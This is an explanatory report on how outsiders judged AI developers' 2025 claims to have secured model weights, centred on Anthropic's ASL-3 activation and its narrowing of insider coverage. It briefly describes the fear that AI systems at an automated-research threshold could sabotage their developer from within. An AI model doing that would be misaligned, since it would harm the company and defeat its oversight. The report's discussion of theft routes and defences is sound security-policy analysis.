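# Outside scrutiny of AI developers' claims to have reached higher security tiers

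## What does it mean to say that a stricter security tier is in force?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies that promise stronger protection as the models gain dangerous abilities. Part of that protection guards against theft of the model itself, and developers grade it in security tiers, which are named levels of defence. Most tiers specify the kinds of attacker the company should be able to keep out. In 2025 four developers, Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok), began to say that their strongest models might help extremists make biological weapons. All four cited their security as part of the reason the models were still safe to offer. Outsiders cannot see that security, but they can read the claims closely if they know what a tier protects and what brings it into force.

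### Weights, and what theft undoes

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. In its study of how to secure weights, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thought companies would find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, and that a thief might infer it from the weights anyway. Frontier weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to spot. Even so, RAND counted at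 least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that ranked among the best of their time, at Meta and Mistral.

Theft matters so much because most of a developer's other safeguards run on its own computers. When people use Claude or ChatGPT through the company's service, the company can screen questions and answers with classifiers (smaller models that look for forbidden content), watch for suspicious accounts and close them. These deployment safeguards don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. A stolen copy keeps this training, but whoever holds the weights can undo it. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies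 their makers' policies, likewise warns that deployment measures work only while the developer keeps secure possession of the weights.

Whoever steals a model's weights may not be the one who misuses them. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), pointed out that a sophisticated group could steal the weights and then sell them, publish them or store them carelessly, and complained that the companies avoid discussing this. A company that considers only whether amateur bioterrorists could break into its systems overlooks more capable thieves from whom those amateurs could get the weights.

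### Thresholds and standards

Developers promise to strengthen security if a specified condition is met. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP, 2025), the condition is a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability. The threshold at issue in 2025 was CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic must then apply the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which has a security half, concerning theft, and a deployment half, concerning misuse through Anthropic's own service.

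Anthropic must also apply the stricter protections when it has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. On 22 May 2025 it announced ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having settled whether the model needed them. It called the step proactive and kept open the option of removing the protections if further tests were favourable. In an announcement like this, the company says only that it cannot rule out that the model needs the protections, but it claims without qualification that its defences meet the standard.

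Under OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then requires misuse safeguards before deployment and security controls during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels and recommends a security level for each, both for the company and for the whole field. xAI has no such tiers. Its security statement, as quoted by METR, applies regardless of what the model can do. Its numerical threshold for biology and chemistry is that the model answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions, which measures the model's behaviour and gives little information about its ability.

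### RAND's five levels

Outsiders mostly use the scale in RAND's 2024 report to compare tiers across companies. RAND interviewed about thirty experts, listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in, and estimated which attackers could manage each. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, are based on those estimates. Each level is the protection a system needs to thwart a given class of attacker.

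The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for the claims of 2025. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 adds disgruntled employees, criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. RAND grouped these attackers because robust defence against them takes comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

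The table sets the developers' tiers beside RAND's. Only Google DeepMind built its tiers on the RAND scale, so the other placements are rough.

| RAND level | Attackers the system should withstand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – | – | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts; no insiders | ASL-2 | High (a guess, since OpenAI names no attacker) | Level 2, for misuse thresholds |
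| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | ASL-3, with some insiders out of scope | – | Level 3, for models that greatly speed up AI research |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | – | – | Level 4, for models that fully automate AI research |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | ASL-4 | – | – |

ASL numbers do not correspond to SL numbers. ASL-3 covers much the same outside attackers as SL3, but since 14 May 2025 it has excluded insiders whom SL3 includes. The mismatch is clearer at the next tier, where Anthropic wants ASL-4 security to stop state-level adversaries and Stein-Perlman likens it to SL5. An announcement that ASL-3 is in force is therefore not, on its own, evidence that a company has reached SL3.

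OpenAI is the hardest to place. It requires six practices for High-capability models, including threat modelling, access management and auditing, but does not specify which attackers they should stop. Stein-Perlman guessed that its security was slightly above SL2. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has since introduced a "Security Level 2+" for misuse thresholds, which takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

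RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, a list of concrete measures. For SL3 it includes approval by several people for sensitive access, an insider threat programme and attack exercises by an elite outside team. RAND described these benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and Google DeepMind follows the goals of each level rather than the listed measures. Security teams have good reason to want that freedom, since their systems differ, but it leaves outsiders without a checklist. Even a long list of measures would prove less than it seems to, because strength against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. An attacker could steal a forgotten, badly guarded second copy of the weights however well the first was protected. Outside estimates of where companies stand are therefore rough. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation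 FAR.AI, the speaker said most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, but presented this as a personal estimate, with no public statement to support it.

### The claims of 2025

Until May 2025, security had little bearing on whether a developer could call its model safe. As Stein-Perlman explains, a company can argue that a model lacks dangerous abilities, or that it is safe even if it has them. Developers had relied on the first argument, under which a theft would be a commercial disaster but pose little weapons risk, because the stolen model could not help build a weapon. Once a developer concedes that its model might help, it must show both that extremists cannot get that help through the company's service and that they cannot get the model's weights.

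The concessions came within about three months:

- May 2025: Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4. It said that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and extended the same treatment to Claude Opus 4.1 in August.
- July 2025: OpenAI, for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks.
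- August 2025: Google DeepMind, for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. It said that it had put SL2 security in place, as its framework recommends.
- August 2025: OpenAI again, for GPT-5.
- August 2025: xAI, for Grok 4, which it had released in July. It said that its security was sufficient to stop theft by "a motivated non-state actor".

The companies made this concession only about help to extremists, not about help to states. They also kept to the older argument for somewhat weaker models of the same period, such as Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro. Stein-Perlman did not think the companies' tests supported that argument. By then, frontier models were beating almost all expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions drawn from the experts' own specialities. Making a working weapon takes more than answering written questions well, but such scores make it hard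 to defend a confident claim that the models are harmless.

### Who examined them

Most of the scrutiny came from a handful of people, and none of the work described here involved inspecting the systems that hold the weights. Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch and grades developers on public scorecards, read the companies' model reports and safety policies. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, compared successive versions of Anthropic's policy, which anyone could have done because Anthropic (2026) keeps old versions online, several with a marked-up copy of the changes. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, used the same policy and a public exchange with an Anthropic employee about what it covers.

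The journalist Garrison Lovely had slightly more access to Anthropic. For Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day Opus 4 was released, Lovely questioned an Anthropic spokesperson and printed the answers, later adding a further response received after publication. Lovely also disclosed funding from the Omidyar Network, an investor in Anthropic. METR based its comparison on the published policies of twelve companies. It is not wholly detached, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

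An observer with that kind of access can show that a claim is vague, conflicts with the company's own policy, or is inconsistent with what comparable firms achieve. Nobody can tell from a policy document whether a particular defence would hold.

### Four questions to ask of a claim

Arguments about these announcements tend to run together four things that can come apart.

- Is the claim specific? If a company names the attackers it can keep out, a break-in by one of them would count against it. OpenAI's statement that it had minimised the risks sufficiently gives a critic much less to test.
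- Is it true? xAI did name its attacker. Stein-Perlman nevertheless found the claim very implausible, partly because few technology companies are that secure and even Google does not claim to be.
- Is the level high enough? Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 struck Stein-Perlman as "totally credible" and also as inadequate for a model that might help extremists. A company can do exactly what it said and still have promised too little.
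- Is the company bound by it? The policies were voluntary, and Obsolete reported that Anthropic was itself the judge of whether it had complied, with no penalty for a breach beyond the harm to its reputation. The company can also change the text. Anthropic narrowed which insiders ASL-3 covers eight days before it activated the standard, and between September 2023 and July 2026 it issued nine versions of the policy, the latest being Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). "ASL-3 is in force" means, in practice, that Anthropic judges itself to meet the wording of that date.

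## What did Anthropic promise and claim when it activated ASL-3 in May 2025?

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it judged itself against less than two pages of text in version 2.2 of the RSP. It has since replaced that text, and by July 2026 the policy covered ASLs in an appendix.

### The text of the standard

Anthropic meets the ASL-3 Security Standard if its measures make it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic did not define "highly protected". It did not specify an acceptable probability of theft, how much an attacker should have to spend or how long the defences should hold. "Most attackers" is clearer, because the policy lists who counts.

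In scope:

- hacktivists, who break into computers for a political cause
- criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- Anthropic's own employees, except (under a footnote changed eight days earlier) those who have or can request access to the systems that process weights
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

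Out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance through a novel attack chain (a new sequence of steps for getting in) or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build novel attack chains from zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about

Whether a state attacker is in scope depends on its method of attack. The same intelligence service is in scope when it sends a phishing email to thousands of companies, but out of scope when it plans an operation specifically against Anthropic. Anthropic does not name the ten or so groups, which it had already excluded in the first version of the policy, in 2023.

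Anthropic justified both exclusions on the grounds that further testing should confirm Opus 4 or a similar model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm. That reasoning concerns only the attackers' own use of the weights and leaves open whether they could steal them.

To show that it passes the test, Anthropic must satisfy four criteria:

1. Threat modelling. It must work out who might attack, what they want and how they would get it, following good practice such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It should also say how it will revise the analysis.
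2. Security frameworks. It must align its defences with industry standards and extend them where necessary. This criterion covers access controls, the integrity of the software and hardware used to build models, monitoring, staffing, and existing guidance such as RAND's report.
3. Audits. It must develop plans to audit the security programme and to share the findings with management.
4. Third-party environments. It must document how models that run on a partner's systems meet the other criteria, a requirement whose reach over cloud companies' staff later came into dispute.

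Much of the detail under these headings follows the words "we expect". For example, Anthropic expects its audits to include independent attack exercises by recognised experts. Because this is an expectation rather than a requirement, a critic would have struggled to call it a breach if Anthropic had commissioned no such exercises. The audit criterion is also loose because a company can have a plan to audit before any auditor has reached a verdict.

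### Who decides, and what follows if the answer is no

Anthropic compiles a Safeguards Report, in which it argues that its measures satisfy the standard. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for making the policy work, who make what Anthropic calls "the ultimate determination". They must then share their decision, the report and any feedback on it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about changes to the policy. The policy gives neither body a vote on whether the company has met the standard.

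Anthropic said it would generally seek expert feedback from inside and outside the company to improve its future methods. It did not promise to seek this feedback before deciding, though it said it would "likely" do so in high-stakes cases. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means. So the people who decide whether Anthropic is "highly protected" also have a large say in what the phrase means. They must approve the safeguards again at least once a year.

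If Anthropic cannot show that it meets the standard, it must restrict deployment and further scaling. The policy sets out how:

- Anthropic may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance but are quicker or simpler. Its example is to store the weights on an isolated network that serves no other purpose and itself meets ASL-3.
- If interim measures will not do, it must delete the weights.
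- Until it meets the security standard, it must not train a model as capable as the one it cannot secure, or more capable. If a model in training gets that far, it must pause.

These consequences are severe, though Anthropic expected to need the harsher ones rarely. They also give the two decision-makers a strong reason to find that the standard is met, because otherwise the company might have to lock away or destroy its best model just as it is ready to sell.

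### The move from measures to outcomes

The standard names so few firm measures because Anthropic took them out in October 2024. The original policy of September 2023 had set an outcome and also listed how to reach it. The outcome was that non-state attackers would be unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and that states could not do so "without significant expense". Among the measures, Anthropic committed itself to:

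- keep a strict inventory of all software used in development and deployment
- centralise and restrict the storage of sensitive weights
- give staff access to weights through managed interfaces, without direct downloads
- sweep its premises for intrusions
- maintain a dedicated security red team (staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses) with continuing access to design and code

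An outsider with a cooperative source inside the company could have asked yes-or-no questions about several of these, such as whether a researcher can download the weights.

Anthropic dropped the list in version 2.0. In the changelog, it described the new requirements as "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused", and said this would let it adapt its safeguards as its understanding improved. It also dropped the promise about states, since state programmes that target the company were now out of scope. Alongside the new policy, Anthropic posted descriptions of seventeen kinds of security control it planned for ASL-3, from hardware purchasing to honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder), but labelled the descriptions "non-binding".

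Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), published five months before the October policy, argued that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last in such a fast-moving field. It suggested setting a goal of defence against non-state actors without fixing the controls in advance, and pairing that goal with an attestation process that included detailed lists of controls, review by disinterested experts and approval by the board. The October policy followed the first part of this proposal more closely than the second. It includes a Safeguards Report, but the board receives the decision without having to approve it, and no disinterested expert has to agree.

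Stein-Perlman objected to the new security standard at once. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024) and the discussion beneath it criticised the standard as "more vague and meta" than the old one, closer to a discussion of security themes than a promise to take particular action once a model crossed a threshold. Stein-Perlman thought it fell far short of the "LeCun test", named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be adequate for a developer whose leaders did not take that risk seriously. The looser requirements made the procedure for checking them "super important", but the procedure amounted to little more than a decision by two executives. Anthropic had also broken a smaller promise. It had said in 2023 that after RAND's report came out, it would publish a fuller list of the ASL-3 measures it had implemented. RAND published the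 report in May 2024, but the list had not appeared.

A commenter in the same discussion disputed the word "vague". The commenter agreed that the new text had lost various specifics, but said it was much more specific about what mattered most, which was which attackers Anthropic had to stop and how it should validate its defences. In the commenter's view, the text's real weakness was imprecise guidance on auditing. Stein-Perlman then added a note announcing a change of mind, reasoning that nobody yet knew which protections to prioritise, so a company that committed to particular ones would waste resources. Stein-Perlman now preferred commitments about outcomes and process, but said that strong versions of them require external auditing.

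The second position seems right about the measures, and one of the controls Anthropic later adopted supports it. The proviso is harder to satisfy. Version 2.2 requires Anthropic to plan audits and report the results to its own management, which falls well short of an outside auditor whose verdict the company must accept.

### "Precautionary and provisional"

Anthropic called the activation a "precautionary and provisional action", in words Obsolete quoted the same day. The decision dated from the launch of Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous leading model, which was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold to stay under ASL-2 but had improved somewhat on tasks that Anthropic uses as proxies for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Opus 4, the company then decided to release its next most advanced model under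 stronger protections even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before they were required and to start fixing their faults early.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks. Some outside testers told Anthropic that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried before. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, and Anthropic did not think it came close to the threshold. Anthropic concluded only that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, so the activation of ASL-3 remained provisional.

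Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that a user could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

"Precautionary" makes the step sound more voluntary than it was. Anthropic said that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure it needed. But the same policy requires ASL-3 until the company has shown that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and Anthropic had not shown that for Opus 4. It could have waited for more test results, but launching the model under ASL-2 that day would have violated its policy.

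### What Anthropic said it had built

The security half of the activation report begins with the attackers that ASL-3 is meant to stop, and its list differs slightly from the policy's. The policy excludes about ten non-state groups. In the report, Anthropic instead excluded "advanced persistent threat (APT)-level actors", which are skilled, well-funded groups that stay hidden in a network for long periods, and gave no number. If more than ten non-state groups work at that level, the report excludes more of them than the policy does.

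Anthropic then considered six routes to the weights. An attacker could use the first four to enter the company's systems, the fifth to get closer to the weights, and the sixth to take the weights out. Anthropic tied allowlisting, change management and outbound limits to particular routes. The other pairings in the table are inferred from what the measures do.

| Route | Example | Measures that bear on it |
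|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, stolen passwords, a stolen laptop | Software allowlisting, detection software |
| Supply chain | A tampered software library or development tool | Change management, package checks, vetted hardware vendors |
| Physical attack | An office break-in, coercion of an employee | Layered office security, guest management |
| Cloud-hosted systems | An attack on an internet-facing server | Restricted storage locations, security review of infrastructure changes |
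| Privilege escalation | Someone with limited access extends it | Two-party control, access according to role |
| Exfiltration | Copying the weights out over the network | Limits on outbound data |

Anthropic's headline figure was "more than 100 new controls". Its shorter announcement called them "different" rather than "new", which is a weaker claim because controls can differ from each other without being new. Work on two-party control, one of the four controls the company singled out, had certainly begun earlier, since Anthropic called it a main area of focus in May 2024. The total also carries little information, because a control can be anything from a rule about visitors to a redesign of the network.

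Two-party control means that no employee can reach the weights alone. An employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account should therefore still be unable to reach the weights. Anthropic said in 2024 that it considered the compromise of an insider's device its highest-risk route of attack, and this control addresses that risk.

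An allowlist blocks every program that the company has not approved, whereas conventional antivirus software blocks programs it recognises as malicious. Anthropic claimed only that its allowlist, together with its detection software, stops "less sophisticated malware" on its devices. The standard also covers corporate spies and organised criminals, some of whom can use more sophisticated malware, so it depends on other defences to stop them when this one fails.

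Anthropic used change management to protect the code in repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. It required extra reviews of some changes, a cryptographic signature on every change and a named team in charge of the most critical parts. It also used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the new checks would not slow engineers much.

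### Why a limit on outbound data helps

Anthropic described three of these four controls as established good practice at other security-conscious organisations. The fourth, which it calls egress bandwidth control, was more experimental. It limits how fast data can leave the computing environment that holds the weights. Because the weights are so large, this limit makes them slower to steal.

Some invented figures show how. Suppose that a model's weights fill 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and that a thief who has already broken in can send data out at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second. The time needed is the size divided by the speed:

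16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

A security team could easily take longer than that to investigate an alert. Now suppose that the company caps all outbound traffic from that environment at 20 megabits (20 million bits) a second:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or a little over nine days.

The thief would also be using the whole allowance, so legitimate transfers would stall and somebody would probably notice. If the team cut the connection after two days, the thief would have about a fifth of the file, which is not a working model. A thief who used only a tenth of the allowance would need about three months and could be discovered on any day.

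The cap on outgoing data does not protect small secrets, because a one-megabyte description of a training technique would leave in under half a second. A thief could also compress the weights. Storing each number in a quarter of the space, with some loss of quality, would cut the transfer time from nine days to just over two. The cap also has to cover every way out, including any route exempted for a large legitimate transfer.

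Above all, the cap has to be low, and Anthropic did not say that its own was low enough. It called its controls "preliminary" and expected "over time" to make it very difficult for a thief to remove the weights before being caught. In the example, a thief could still remove the weights in under four and a half hours with a cap of 1 gigabit a second. Anthropic published no rates, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its cap in May 2025 would have delayed a thief by hours or weeks. Anthropic did claim that imposing limits had already made suspicious transfers easier to detect, because it had been forced to learn how data flows out of its systems.

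Egress control is also the best evidence for Stein-Perlman's second thoughts. Anthropic did not include it in the measures it prescribed in 2023 or the plans it posted in October 2024, so a policy that bound the company to a fixed list would not have required it.

### The staffing figures

The standard attaches a number to staffing: Anthropic expected security at this level to need roughly 5–10% of employees. Anthropic has published two counts of its own, a year apart, in different words:

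- In May 2024, Anthropic said that "around 8%" of employees were "working on security-adjacent areas", and that it expected the proportion to grow.
- In May 2025, Anthropic said that 5.2% of employees "work on security and security-adjacent roles", and that this fulfilled its commitment.

Taken at face value, these figures show a fall of about a third in the year when the company was preparing for a stricter standard, but they may not measure the same thing. The 2025 count covers both security and security-adjacent roles, so it looks at least as broad as the earlier count. However, "working on areas" could include engineers who spent part of their time on security, while "roles" suggests people with security jobs. Anthropic did not define "security-adjacent" in either document.

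The security team could also have grown while its share of staff fell. A hypothetical company of 500 with 8% of its staff in security has 40 people on that team; if the company doubles in size and the share drops to 5.2%, it has 52. But Anthropic reported no growth in the share, contrary to its forecast, and only just stayed within its own 5–10% range. When that range appeared in October 2024, Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic apparently did not expect to exceed the 8% it already had.

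### What the report left open

Anthropic publicly justified its ASL-3 deployment measures in more depth than its security measures. It said it believed the deployment measures met the standard, and it made the case in a separate report. For security, the activation report includes a table that matches measures to the four criteria, but no argument that together they amount to "highly protected". Some reticence is reasonable, since a detailed account of the defences would help attackers. The company also listed four certifications and said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to an early design of its ASL-3 controls, but it did not describe the auditors' findings.

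Anthropic acknowledged that its work was unfinished and that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as its first next step. An exception may be harmless, such as an old machine that cannot run the approved software and holds nothing of value, or serious, such as a forgotten, badly guarded copy of the weights. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions there were on 22 May, or whether any involved the weights.

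## Did Anthropic narrow its insider-threat commitment in order to meet it?

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed which of its employees the ASL-3 Security Standard covers, and on 22 May it announced that it had put the standard into effect. A day later Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), objected that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" was not how a safety policy should work.

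Anthropic gave a different reason for the change, saying that the danger did not justify the protection. No public evidence shows that the company was failing the old standard. But the employee who led a later rewrite of the policy wrote in 2026 that the standard, on one reading, had been unrealistic to meet in the time available, and the 14 May wording excludes that reading.

### The footnote before and after

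Anthropic made the change in a footnote to the line of the standard that lists "internal employees" among the attackers it must stop. The line itself, which is in the main text, is the same in version 2.1 of the policy, which took effect on 31 March 2025, and in version 2.2, which replaced it six weeks later.

In version 2.1, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". An employee had to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state to fall outside the standard. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to mitigate "basic insider risk" and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", so that either property was enough. It also defined two terms:

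- A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems, or can request time-limited access.

These definitions depend only on access, even though "sophisticated" usually suggests skill. A gifted hacker in the finance department counts as a basic insider, while a careless junior researcher with a login to the machines that train Claude counts as a sophisticated one.

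Some invented cases show what changed:

| Who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| An office manager with no access, acting alone | In scope | In scope |
| A researcher with access who is angry at the company | In scope | Out of scope |
| An engineer who can request access, bribed by a criminal gang | In scope | Out of scope |
| An employee with no access, coerced by a foreign state | Unclear | Out of scope |
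| A researcher with access who is a highly skilled foreign agent | Out of scope | Out of scope |

Version 2.1 was unclear about whether the coerced employee was in scope. The footnote included such a person unless they were highly sophisticated, but the main text already excluded state programmes that target Anthropic by compromising an insider. Adding state-compromised insiders to the exclusions therefore changed little. The cases of the angry researcher and the bribed engineer matter more, because no state is involved and the old footnote did not exclude them.

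Even for those two, the old text was no guarantee. Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most" insider risk, so a single researcher who could have stolen the weights would not have proved that Anthropic had broken its commitment. But Anthropic promises much less in the new text, which covers employees who would have to break into the relevant systems to steal anything. These employees have some advantages over an outside hacker, such as a company laptop and their colleagues' trust, but they lack the most important one, which is existing access to those systems.

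"Quietly" fairly describes how Anthropic presented the change, although the company did not hide it. On its version history page, Anthropic called it "a minor revision", stated which insiders it now excluded, and linked to a marked-up copy. In its activation report, Anthropic listed "basic insiders" among the attackers it meant to stop and referred readers to version 2.2 for the distinction, but did not mention that the distinction was eight days old. The shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, listed "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats" among the things the company would continue to improve.

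### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog at the end of the policy, with one argument for each of the two capability thresholds that require ASL-3 security.

For weapons, Anthropic said the danger comes from many people having access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely than theft to give them that access. It added that relatively few employees might be able to steal the model, so they do not significantly affect the risk.

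A model reaches the other threshold, AI R&D-4, if it could take over the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. At this threshold, the company feared that AI systems would sabotage it from within, which generally does not require stealing the weights.

The weapons argument is partly persuasive, because a jailbreak posted online can reach anyone with an account, whereas a stolen copy of the model starts with one holder. Greenblatt replied that as models become more valuable, people will have other reasons to steal them, and a model stolen for money could still spread widely. Greenblatt still had some sympathy for the view that security matters less at the weapons threshold, but objected more strongly to the argument about automated research, where a stolen model could speed up the work of hostile or less careful developers.

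The changelog is in some tension with Anthropic's own activation report, in which the company warned that stolen weights could give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" that its threat model centres on. Theft can be both unlikely and very harmful, but then the case for excluding staff depends on how unlikely it is that any of them will steal the weights, which depends partly on how many of them could.

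Both of Anthropic's arguments also apply to outsiders. If theft adds little to either danger, it is hard to see why the policy requires ASL-3 security at these thresholds at all, even against criminals and corporate spies. To justify excluding staff in particular, Anthropic needed a reason to worry less about them than about outsiders, and the only one in the changelog is that few staff could carry out a theft.

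Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, offered a better reason six months later, in the discussion beneath Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). He argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, that it is hard to secure anything against them, and that the extra benefit of doing so is limited because a company already has selfish reasons to keep the group small and vet it. This is a reasonable defence of a lower standard for trusted staff, but it still relies on the group being small.

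### How many people does the exclusion cover?

Greenblatt's first argument was that nobody outside Anthropic knew what fraction of employees it had excluded, because the company had not explained what it meant by "systems that process model weights". Greenblatt tentatively guessed that the phrase covers anyone who can work on the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface. That could be a large share of the technical staff, since the company's researchers train and modify models.

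Read literally, the phrase covers more people than the weights' official users. The servers that run Claude for customers have to load the weights to answer questions, so they process weights just as the training machines do. An engineer who maintains those servers could count as a sophisticated insider without having permission to open the weights.

The words "can request" widen the excluded group again. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to remove persistent, high-privilege access to the weights and grant temporary access when someone needed it. This improves security because a stolen password would not give access to the weights by default. But it does not shrink the excluded group, since the definition treats employees who can request access the same as those who already have it. If any employee can submit a request, then the definition, read literally, leaves Anthropic with no basic insiders.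 The company presumably meant people whose requests it would consider, but it did not write that.

The same plans included giving researchers convenient tools "without direct access to model weights". If Anthropic had largely finished that work by May 2025, the number of people who could realistically steal the weights might have been small, as the company claimed in its changelog without giving a figure.

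The only public figures for how many people the exclusion covers come from an argument in November 2025, and they are an outsider's estimates. Habryka had assumed that it covered 50 to 100 people, as had the people Habryka asked. Habryka estimated 2,000 to 3,000 on a broader reading that included staff at the cloud companies that host Claude. Karnofsky replied that insiders at Anthropic would outnumber those at its partners, and doubted that thousands of the partners' staff had authorised access to the weights.

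Karnofsky also admitted having taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, which is narrower than the published definition. The definition had been in force for six months by then, and Karnofsky was "not sure (even after asking around)" why Anthropic had worded it as it did. If one of the people responsible for the policy could not explain the wording, outsiders had little hope of working out whom it covered.

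Karnofsky promised to push for clearer wording in the next version. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. By July 2026 it was using ASLs only to describe protections it already maintained, because it had decided that lists of required controls for future levels were too rigid. It left the May 2025 changelog entry unchanged.

### Hackers who use an insider's account

Second, Greenblatt argued that Anthropic cannot easily exclude insiders from its commitment and still stop the outsiders it covers. Hackers typically break into an employee's account and use its access. If a researcher could take the weights, so could a criminal gang that had taken over the researcher's account, and the commitment still covers organised cybercrime by any route. Greenblatt therefore doubted that Anthropic could be "highly protected" against such gangs without meeting the old requirement, at least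 if the exclusion covers many people.

An illustration with invented figures shows why the number of people matters. Suppose that each account with access to the weights has a 1% chance of falling to hackers over some period, and that the accounts fall independently of one another. The chance that all *n* accounts survive is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one falls is

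1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This comes to 39.5% with 50 accounts and 99.3% with 500. Each account is just as safe in the larger company, but the gang needs only one.

The calculation assumes that one account is enough to reach the weights. Anthropic's two-party control, under which a second person must approve each request for access, is meant to make that assumption false. Suppose now that the gang must take over two accounts, one to make the request and one to approve it, and that any account holder can approve any other. The chance that at least two accounts fall is

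1 − 0.99ⁿ − *n* × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

| Accounts with access | One account is enough | Two accounts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 96.0% |

Two-party control greatly reduces the gang's chance in the small group but barely changes it in the large one, because two careless people there are almost as easy to find as one. If only ten other people could approve requests, though, the gang would need one of the 500 accounts and one of the ten approvers' accounts, and its chance would drop to about 9.5%. Anthropic did not publish how many people can request access or how many can approve it.

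These figures leave out some factors that would make a real attack easier and others that would make it harder. One phishing campaign or software flaw can expose many accounts together, and a gang that controls one account can use it to deceive the owner's colleagues. An approver might also accept a plausible request without being hacked. But the gang would have to get past the physical security key and then move a very large file out of the network unnoticed. Greenblatt's inference is therefore weaker than it first appears, because taking over one account does not automatically give a hacker the weights, provided that the second approval is a real check.

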